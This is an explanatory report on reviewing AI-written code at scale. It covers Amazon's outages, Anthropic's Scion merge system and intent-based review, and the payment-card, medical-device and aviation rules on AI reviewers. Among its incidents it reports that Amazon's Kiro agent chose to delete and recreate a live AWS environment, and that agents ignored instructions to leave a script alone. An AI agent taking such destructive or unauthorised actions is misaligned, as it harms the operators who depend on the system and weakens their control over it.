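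Amazon says that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't date the incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, the one the documents link to Q. If so, the much larger outage on 5 March had a different cause. Roytburg's headline attributes the site's crashes in general to the wiki advice.

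The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. It is unclear from the reports whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.

The first version of the document and Amazon's statement could both be accurate because they cover different things. Amazon's statement is about one week and code that AI wrote. The document covered several months, and an "AI-assisted" change could be one that an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI for advice.

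Amazon has also said it hasn't seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register's observation that the company has released no data that outsiders could use to check this. They would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many in each group caused an incident, so a list of outages that involved AI wouldn't be enough.

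### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, traces the reported requirement to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce systems, while PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* traces it to the briefing note. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and said in a public statement that reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools are false.

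Other publications repeated the rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes it as already in force. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats similar reviews as Amazon's response to the outages and recommends that other companies do the same on their most important systems. Neither article adds independent evidence that the rule existed.

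NDTV and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* both describe a 90-day "code safety reset", based on reports of internal documents. The reset covers about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Two people must review each change to these systems, and engineers must record it in a documentation and approval tool. An automated system also enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this temporary "controlled friction" and said Amazon would meanwhile invest in longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

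The reset may explain part of the disagreement. It reportedly requires approvals for every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so Amazon could add approvals and still truthfully deny having a new rule for engineers who use AI. That doesn't explain the claim about junior and mid-level engineers, which may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped or a misunderstanding.

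### The AWS incident involving Kiro

The February rebuttal concerned an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One senior employee said engineers had let the agent act without human intervention.

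Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a wrongly configured role (a set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The statement doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both accounts may be right, since the agent could have made a bad decision that the wrong permissions allowed it to carry out.

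The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of Amazon. Neither incident was the large AWS outage of October 2025 that took down Fortnite and Reddit. According to PC Gamer, that outage came from an error in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use.

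### Whether Amazon's remedies would have worked

Requiring a second reviewer would not have prevented the outage of 5 March if the engineer could deploy the change without even one approval. Software that blocks the deployment of unapproved changes might have prevented it, and the reset's automated system may do this. Reviewers would then have had a chance to find the fault, but the reports don't say what was wrong with the change, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed it.

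Gradual rollout could have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had missed the fault. Suppose the same change had gone to 5 per cent of shoppers, and software had stopped it after 20 minutes. If orders were lost at a steady rate over the six hours, the loss would have been

6,300,000 × 0.05 × (20 ÷ 360) = 17,500 orders

This assumes that Amazon could have limited the change to some shoppers, which isn't possible for every system. A sudden fall in orders is at least easy to measure, unlike a decline in Claude's reasoning.

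In the outage involving the wiki, a senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the advice was out of date. A reviewer who relied on the same wiki would have added little. A rule for AI-assisted changes also depends on engineers saying when they have used AI, and an engineer who only asked AI for advice might not think to mention it.

Amazon says it has addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance, which should prevent similar mistakes. It also concedes that its systems let the engineer's error affect more than it should have. Limits on how far one mistake can spread would address that weakness whether the bad advice came from an AI or a colleague.

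After the Kiro incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A colleague who checked the role before it was used might have noticed that its permissions were too broad. But an agent can delete a live environment without creating a pull request, so there may be no diff to review and no release to test. A more direct safeguard would be to deny the agent permission to delete the environment, or to require a person to confirm the deletion.

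Approvals also take up people's time. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and PC Gamer quotes a long-serving employee who said the growing workload "just feels untenable". Overworked reviewers may approve changes without studying them. On the podcast SE Radio (2026), in the month of the outages, Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, said he wants teams to write explicit specifications and generate automated tests from them, to catch regressions without reading every line. Such tests could find many faults in code, but they wouldn't correct an old wiki page or a role with too many permissions.

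Engineers' incentives may also matter, because someone judged on how many changes they make has a reason to avoid a slow approval process. In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo urges engineers to use AI in their daily work but says it is best to judge them on long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm as targets, but says they still correlate well with the results Amazon wants.

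Each company's remedy partly reflects what had gone wrong. Anthropic's faulty change had already passed several reviews, so another approval would probably have made little difference. At Amazon, the change behind the largest outage had reportedly skipped the approval process, so enforcing that process was a reasonable first step.

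## Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day and testing after the merge

When Anthropic chose its remedies for the April faults, its engineers and agents were merging at most about 3,000 changes a day into its main codebase. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day as of September. The company now puts more effort into tests that run between merge and deployment, and at least one of its teams no longer reads every line it approves.

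### How much reading that would take

The figure of 30,000 merges is probably for a very busy day. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. By comparison, GitHub (2024) reported in March 2024 that more than 500 of its engineers were merging 2,500 pull requests a month into its main repository.

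If a person spent ten minutes reading each change, the work would add up as follows:

| Merges a day | One merge every | Reading time a day | People reading for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 35 seconds | 417 hours | 52 |
| 17,000 | 5 seconds | 2,833 hours | 354 |
| 30,000 | 3 seconds | 5,000 hours | 625 |

Ten minutes is enough to review a small change but not a large one. Even at one minute per change, reviewers would spend 500 hours reading on the busiest day, and a minute is barely long enough to read the description.

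### Reviewing intent instead of lines

Anthropic's growth overloaded Git, which normally gives each user a full copy of a project's history. For Anthropic's main branch, that history is nearly 100 gigabytes. A team of seven built a replacement called Scion, which keeps the history on servers and sends each agent only the files it needs. The team also built a review tool called Antique and half a dozen related systems, and moved the company onto them in five months. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, a similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though Google's task was harder.

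Scion is a demanding test of lighter review because a serious bug in it could disrupt everyone who works on the codebase. In a passage quoted by Second Thoughts, Anthropic says that team members still review every change to Scion, but now examine what the change is meant to do instead of reading every line. The engineers all consider Claude better than they are at writing code, but they often had to tell it "no" because it sometimes broke one of the system's basic constraints to make a piece of code work.

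A reviewer who knows the system's design can catch that kind of mistake without reading much code. Suppose an agent proposes that every machine keep a full copy of the history in case it loses its connection. The code might be flawless, but the reviewer can reject the change because Scion was built to avoid full copies and its design assumes that agents are always online.

Engineers also had to stop Claude from adding complexity to deal with unlikely problems. Anthropic partly blames adversarial review, in which a model looks for flaws in a change, and calls the method very effective but sometimes "myopic". At the web shop, the reviewing model might flag the possibility of an order for a billion teaspoons, and the coding agent might add 300 lines of safeguards. A person can decide that the shop doesn't need them.

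Reviewing intent is much less useful when the aim is right but the code is wrong. A reviewer who reads only the intent, "Give 10 per cent off baskets of £50 or more", won't see that the code discounts only baskets over £50. Such a reviewer would also miss the placeholder number that limited Bun's filenames. The reviewer also depends on an accurate description, and an agent that has misunderstood its own change will describe it wrongly.

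Scion's team relies on tests to catch those faults. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, Claude wrote code quickly enough for the team to add extensive simulations and fuzzing within the five months. Anthropic calls Scion one of the best-tested codebases its engineers have worked on, though that is the team's own opinion. Scion suits automated testing because a test can store a file, retrieve it and check that nothing has changed. During the migration, the team could also check Scion's files against Git's, since both systems should return the same files.

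### What is known about review elsewhere at Anthropic

Other teams at the company may not review code the way the Scion team does. One team spent two weeks in August making the claude.ai website and desktop app faster, and merged more than 3,000 changes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), Claude found the slow parts and wrote the fixes, while people set the goals and approved every change. At one point more than 150 threads of work were running, so the approvers may not have had long to look at each change.

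ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* (2026) summarises remarks by Anthropic staff about their product teams. Claude Tag, an agent that people direct from the messaging service Slack, gets 65 per cent of product pull requests merged, and AI classifiers do some of the reviewing. The 65 per cent measures how much work the agent does, and a person could still have approved every one of those pull requests.

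Anthropic's new tools would allow stricter checks on sensitive code. @IT reports that Antique can distinguish changes that only edit comments from those that alter sensitive logic, and that Scion can control access to individual directories. A company with such tools could merge a corrected comment without human review and require a named engineer's approval for any change to the login code. The tools alone don't show which changes to a product such as Claude Code a person at Anthropic must read.

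Anthropic also tries to prevent some security faults before review. According to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, its security teams used to write guidelines for secure coding but found them hard to enforce. Anthropic now puts the guidelines in CLAUDE.md files, which Claude Code reads before it starts work, and in instructions shared across the company. When an agent discovers a new class of bug, Anthropic updates the guidance to prevent the same mistake in later code.

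This can save a reviewer from making the same comment hundreds of times, much as Sumner's corrections to his workflows did at Bun. But it works best on kinds of fault someone has already recognised. Agents also don't always follow written rules, as MacIver found when he told them to leave a script alone, so a team would still need to check the code.

### Why a single queue can't keep up

The web shop's discount rule and its switch to pence each worked alone but failed together. Git can combine such changes automatically if they alter different files. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* distinguishes conflicts like this from the ones Git detects, where two changes edit the same text.

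A merge queue can catch these conflicts, but it takes time. If the tests take half an hour and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge 48 changes a day, which is plenty for a company that merges 20. To merge 30,000, the queue would have to finish each test run in less than three seconds.

A single developer with enough agents can reach this limit. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou describes how the programmer Steve Yegge runs about forty agents on an online game, producing roughly 175 changes a day. His build takes about half an hour. He tested changes in batches of ten and looked for the faulty change whenever a batch failed, but his queue still grew to 166 changes. He then abandoned the queue and began merging 120 to 150 changes at once, leaving agents to repair whatever broke.

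Larger companies have kept their queues by testing changes in parallel. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Uber was already receiving about one change a minute in its earlier years, while its tests took 10 to 30 minutes. Uber's system identifies which parts of the codebase each change affects and treats two changes as independent if they affect entirely separate parts. It also uses machine learning to predict which changes will fail, so it can start testing the most likely combinations early. But by Uber's definition, a change to a part that everything depends on conflicts with nearly every other change.

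At Anthropic's peak rate, about 625 changes would arrive during a half-hour test run. They would form about 195,000 pairs (625 × 624 ÷ 2), any of which could in principle contain a conflict like the web shop's. *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French report on the redesign, says that hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge while Anthropic's tests run. @IT adds that a traditional queue, which locks the whole repository for each merge, doesn't work at this rate. Anthropic therefore focuses on automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude fixes the conflicts that result.

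Anthropic may still run many tests before the merge. Its CI system fetches code about 25 million times a day, or more than 800 times for each of 30,000 merges. That total doesn't show whether the tests run before or after the merge.

In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou argues that companies should make the merge queue faster and more parallel instead of abandoning it, because it is the only place where a team can control what enters the shared code. He sells merge queues, as he admits. His argument is strongest for teams whose tests can still keep up with the volume of changes, which is probably most teams. Anthropic doesn't recommend Scion as a general replacement for Git.

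### Finding one fault among a thousand changes

Testing after the merge means that many changes may have gone in before anyone notices a fault. Suppose each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and that the faults are independent. The chance that a release of 1,000 changes contains none is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

so nearly two thirds of such releases would have at least one. A release of 100 changes would be clean about 90 per cent of the time. Smaller releases don't reduce the total number of faults, since ten releases of 100 still contain one on average, but most of them can go out while engineers deal with the faulty one. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. At that rate, 30,000 merges would bring in about 30 serious faults a day.

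If a test reveals the fault, engineers can find the change that caused it by bisection, or repeated halving. With 1,000 changes to search, they first test the code as it stood after the first 500. If the test fails, the faulty change is among those 500, and if it passes, the faulty change is in the second half. Each run halves the number of changes left to search, so ten runs are enough for 1,000 changes (2^10 = 1,024).

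With half-hour runs, the search takes five hours, during which another 6,250 changes could merge at Anthropic's peak rate. Some of them may depend on the faulty change, which would make it harder to revert. A team with spare computers can search faster by testing nine evenly spaced versions at once, which cuts the number of suspect changes to a tenth each round. That takes three rounds, or an hour and a half, but uses 27 runs instead of ten.

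Testing after the merge can still save a lot of computing. Running the full test suite on each of 30,000 changes takes 30,000 runs. Testing them in batches of 1,000 takes 30 runs. If 30 of the changes are broken, finding each one takes about ten more, for a total of roughly 330. But if one change in 20 were broken, finding all 1,500 would take about 15,000 runs, and the shared code would almost never work. So the saving depends on quick checks that keep most broken changes from being merged.

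Halving also works badly when a failure is intermittent. If a faulty version fails the test only half the time, a single run may pass by luck and send the search into the wrong half. Running the test five times at each step reduces the chance of missing the fault at that step to about 3 per cent (0.5^5), but a ten-step search then takes 50 runs. If five of the ten versions tested contain the faulty change, the search will still miss it about 15 per cent of the time.

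Test failures unrelated to the code cause the opposite error, in which a change gets blamed for a failure it didn't cause. In *Your CI Pipeline Wasn't Built for This*, Danjou estimates that about 90 per cent of test failures on his company's main branch are temporary problems such as network timeouts. He once watched Claude Code mistakenly attribute one of these failures to its own change. It added unnecessary code, hit a different unreliable test and tried to fix that too. After forty minutes it had introduced two regressions and fixed no real bugs. A company that relies on agents to repair the shared code after the merge therefore needs to know which failures the code caused.

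When two changes work separately but fail together, halving finds whichever merged second. In the web shop, that was the switch to pence, but the line that needs correcting is in the discount rule. Somebody has to know what each change was for. Danjou's main objection to Yegge's method is that this knowledge disappears in a large batch, because the agents that wrote the changes have finished and no longer have their reasons in memory.

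A short statement of intent attached to each change would preserve some of that knowledge, so the Scion team's kind of review could make faults easier to repair as well as catching bad ideas. A permanent record of the agents' work, like the one StrongDM keeps, would preserve more, but neither would help repair a fault until a test or a user exposed it.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's published results for Scion mostly concern speed and computing resources. Scion needs about a two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the Git servers it replaced, and tests get their code in seconds instead of minutes. Anthropic also assigns Claude agents to watch individual components for unusual behaviour, and says they notice subtle problems that people used to miss. These accounts don't give the share of faulty changes that reach users, so readers can't tell whether it rose or fell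 as merges increased.

The closest thing to a safety result comes from the team that made claude.ai faster. Anthropic says none of the team's roughly 3,000 changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. As with StrongDM's 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 30 incidents a day at 30,000 daily merges. Small faults may also have reached customers without counting as incidents.

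The team took precautions that may explain much of its success. It put risky changes behind nearly 200 feature flags, switches that turn new code on or off without another release, and released the riskiest changes to employees first. It also had a clear number to improve, which made success easier to test than it is for most features. Claude counted the processor instructions that a task used, because timings varied too much, and a CI check rejected any change that raised the count.

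Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write at least 82.6 per cent of its new code. Incidents rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Honeycomb now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of trying to hold the number of incidents steady.

Honeycomb's experience may not apply to Anthropic, but it shows how much safer each change has to become as volume grows. A company that merges 12 times as many changes has to cut its incident rate per change by about 92 per cent to have no more incidents than before.

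## What rules for payment cards, medical devices and aircraft require

Anthropic can decide for itself which changes a person must read. A company that takes card payments, makes medical devices or writes aircraft software has less freedom, because outside rules require it to carry out certain checks and keep certain records. Most of these rules predate coding agents, so it is often unclear whether they allow an AI to do a reviewer's job.

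The rules also differ in legal force. US medical-device manufacturers must obey a federal regulation. PCI DSS, which protects card data, is an industry standard. It applies to merchants through the card brands' rules, which also bind the banks that process their payments, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025). DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is also from an industry body, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets airworthiness law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) doesn't require this route, but a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

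### Payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires a company to review its bespoke and custom software for security flaws and correct what it finds before releasing the software. The review must check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for both existing and emerging kinds of vulnerability. People, automated tools or both may do the review.

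Manual review also requires a reviewer who didn't write the code and who knows about code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change before release. "Management" here means someone formally accountable for controlling releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. So if an engineer at the web shop changes the payment page by hand, a second person must review the change and a third must approve it.

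A company that relies on automated review avoids those conditions, but "authorized parties" must still approve every change to its live systems. The company must record that approval, the reason for the change and its effect on security. It must also test that the change doesn't weaken security and have a way to return to a secure state if something goes wrong. Finally, it must separate people's roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

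An AI reviewer could probably satisfy the review requirement, because PCI DSS doesn't limit which automated processes count, though it doesn't mention AI reviewers. Vercel similarly concluded that its compliance framework doesn't require manual peer review. The approval requirement is harder for an AI to satisfy. The guidance beside it says that individuals with suitable authority and knowledge should approve changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* more explicitly advise against letting AI give management-level approvals, because an AI can't accept responsibility. They also advise against fully automating the process from writing code to deploying it. AI may still write, test and deploy software, and advise the person who approves it.

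These principles are guidance, so they don't change what PCI DSS requires. They also don't specify how much the approver has to know. In an example about security patches, a person could approve each system separately or give blanket approval, depending on the risk. Under the principles, one individual should be responsible for an AI's actions, but that person might not understand what the AI wrote, as with the code nobody reads at StrongDM.

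PCI DSS requires code review before release but has no rule about merging, so a company could merge changes first as long as it reviews all of them before they go live. Passing a release test wouldn't normally be enough, because the standard requires review as well as testing. A company can design its own control if it meets a stated objective, which for code review is that nobody can exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities. Tests alone are weak evidence of that, as the flaws in vinext showed.

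PCI DSS also doesn't settle who counts as the author when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the engineer who gave it the task could act as the independent reviewer, but if the engineer is the author, a colleague has to review the change. Treating the engineer as the author fits the standard's purpose better, because an engineer who worded the request badly may overlook the same mistake in the code. The choice would affect many changes because, as Agarwal and colleagues found, the developer who runs an agent is often the only person who examines its work.

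A careful PCI review could ignore the web shop's "more than 50" mistake because it isn't a security flaw. The refund fault is closer to being one. PCI DSS requires developers to guard against abuse of business logic, and a customer who noticed the fault could make £6 each time they bought and returned £60 of saucepans.

The payment card rules may change. In June and July 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council invited suggestions for the next version, including on AI, in its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1*. Some companies already require more than the current standard does. In an interview for the Council's *The AI Exchange*, the security firm atsec says its employees must review AI-generated code by hand before they use it.

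### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its quality rules for medical devices on 2 February 2026. According to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026), the old regulation spelled out the requirements itself. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) incorporates ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems, so manufacturers who sell in the US are legally required to follow that standard. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* quotes the FDA as saying that ISO 13485's design requirements, which include validation, apply to every class of device automated with software.

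The FDA distinguishes verification from validation much as Boehm did. Under its 2002 guidance on software validation, testing and code inspection are both ways to verify software, while validation requires evidence that the software meets users' needs and suits its intended use.

Many manufacturers also follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software. The FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can cite it in an application, but the quality regulation doesn't require it. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, puts software in class A if a failure can't cause injury, class B if it could cause minor injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes need more design records and more checks on individual pieces of code. IEC 62304 doesn't cover validation of the finished device, so a manufacturer who follows it still has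 to meet ISO 13485's validation requirements.

Suppose a hospital pump delivers heart medication, and an alarm sounds 60 seconds after the tube becomes blocked. Nurses want to know sooner, so the manufacturer asks a coding agent to cut the delay to 30 seconds. The pump's software is in class C. Under the two standards, the manufacturer would keep records like these:

| Step | What the record shows |
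|---|---|
| Change request | Why nurses want a faster alarm, and that the manufacturer approved the change |
| Risk analysis | Whether the change could cause new harm, such as false alarms that nurses learn to ignore |
| Requirement | "The alarm sounds within 30 seconds of a blockage", with links to the design and tests |
| Code verification | That the new code meets criteria the manufacturer set beforehand |
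| System testing | The results, the software version and the person responsible for the test, including repeats of any earlier tests that the change made out of date |
| Validation | That nurses can use the changed pump safely for its intended purpose |
| Release | The approved version and any known faults that remain |

The agent's alarm might sound after 28 seconds and pass every test of the requirement. But in a simulated ward, patients often lie on the tube for half a minute, so the nurses trying the pump start silencing the alarm. The change passes verification but fails validation. A person reading the diff would not have found the problem, nor would an automated test of the 30-second limit, though a good risk analysis might have.

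ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, and to validate it where appropriate, so a passing system test can't replace the review. The review covers the change and its effects on the device, but it needn't involve reading the diff. IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer choose how to verify code, so a manufacturer could rely on well-designed tests for some or all of it.

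An AI reviewer could therefore supply some of the evidence that the code is correct. The manufacturer would probably have to validate the AI reviewer first, because ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk. The same clause calls for revalidation after changes where appropriate, so the manufacturer might have to repeat the work whenever the AI company updates its model.

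People still have to take part in design reviews, and the records must identify them. ISO 13485 also requires approval of each design change, but it doesn't specify which employee must approve it or whether every pull request needs separate approval. The old regulation required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the work under review. The new regulation is looser on this point, because ISO 13485 requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists but doesn't require independence as clearly.

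Neither ISO 13485 nor IEC 62304 mentions code written by AI. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers models that run inside a product, such as those that read scans, and doesn't specify how a manufacturer should check ordinary code written by an AI agent.

### Aircraft

DO-178C sets objectives that depend on how much harm a software failure could do. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, explains the reasoning behind the objectives at each level. The table takes its account of code coverage from that report, the number of objectives from Rapita Systems, and the level A coverage requirement from *MC/DC Explained for DO-178C*.

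| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Coverage added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Under DO-178C, a company turns the requirements for the aircraft system into requirements for the software. At level D, which covers low-risk software, it must show that the software requirements are accurate, consistent and faithful to the system requirements. It then tests the finished program against the software requirements, including with abnormal inputs. Nobody has to check the source code, so at this level DO-178C allows something close to release-level validation.

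Level C adds more detailed requirements. Programmers write the code from these requirements, and the company must check the code against them. At level B, that check must be independent. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, requires more of the checks to be independent. When a company changes software that the FAA has already approved, it must analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary checks, so even a small edit can lead to a lot of work.

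DO-178C requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If no test ran a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Using coverage to check tests rather than to write them avoids some of the weakness that Basili and Selby found in tests derived from code.

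#### Modified condition/decision coverage

Suppose a plane may use reverse thrust only when its weight is on its wheels and at least one of two wheels is turning:

```python
if weight_on_wheels and (left_turning or right_turning):
    allow_reverse = True
```

Statement coverage requires tests to run every line, which one test can do here. Decision coverage requires the whole expression to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Verifysoft's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* calls two tests that show this for one condition an independence pair. Four tests are enough for all three conditions:

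| Test | Weight on wheels | Left wheel turning | Right wheel turning | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. An expression with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests for MC/DC.

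Suppose a coding agent writes `and` where the code should have `or`, so that the plane allows reverse thrust only when both wheels are turning. One test on the ground with both wheels turning and another in the air would achieve decision coverage, and both would pass. MC/DC would also require tests with only one wheel turning. Those tests would fail, because the code would block reverse thrust when it should allow it.

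But MC/DC can't require a test of a condition that nobody wrote. If the agent left the right wheel out of the code, tests 1, 2 and 3 would all pass and fully cover the faulty code. Only someone who compared the code with the requirement, or wrote test 4 from the requirement, would find the mistake.

#### Where an AI reviewer would fit

Under DO-178C, an independent check is normally one done by someone other than the developer, but a tool can do an equivalent job. A company that relies on a tool's results without checking them usually has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it does what the company needs. The standard doesn't rule out an AI reviewer, but one would be hard to qualify because a language model can give different answers about the same code. If the tool changed, the company would also have to analyse how the change affected that evidence.

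The FAA sets stricter qualification levels for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft than for one that could only miss an error. A coding agent that wrote level A software would need the strictest level if nobody verified its output. If people and tests verify its code in the usual way, the company does not have to qualify the agent. The rules therefore make it easier to use AI to write code than to replace the reviewer.

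Under DO-178C, from level C upwards, passing the final tests can't by itself replace the checks on requirements and code, because those are separate objectives. But Holloway and Graydon point out that the activities described in the standard are only suggestions, so a company can propose another way to meet an objective, such as a formal proof. DO-178C requires companies to control and review changes, but not to have a named person approve each pull request. The FAA approves software as part of a particular product.

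DO-178C dates from 2011 and the FAA's circular from 2017, and neither addresses coding agents. The European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the FAA's circular as closely as practicable.

### Compliance and caught faults

An assessor can confirm that a company carried out a check without learning what the check missed. Assessors for PCI DSS's code review requirement read the company's procedures, interview staff and examine evidence that people or tools reviewed past changes. An hour-long review and a two-minute approval might leave the same record. The standard's guidance describes code review as tiring and recommends small reviews and watching reviewers' workloads, but a company can comply without doing either.

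The assessor must also be a person. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) describes AI as a tool that can't take the assessor's role. So an AI could review a company's code, but a qualified person would have to judge whether that review met the standard.

Aviation's records are far more detailed, but they don't show how much each check contributes either. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting document often don't explain why meeting a set of objectives is enough. The committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but there was little agreement on why. The objectives may work well together, but without data on the faults each one catches, nobody can tell from the standard how much safety a company would lose by replacing a human code check with an AI one. And if the system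 requirements leave out a hazard, a company can meet every objective, implement the requirements correctly, and still produce unsafe software.

In its 2002 guidance, the FDA reported that 242 of the 3,140 medical-device recalls analysed from 1992 to 1998 were due to software. In 192 of those 242, or 79 per cent, someone had introduced the fault while changing the software after its first release. The figures are old, and most of the period came before the FDA's design rules took effect in 1997. They are a good reason to check every change to a device and to retest the whole device afterwards, but they don't show how many of the 192 faults a reviewer could have seen in the code.
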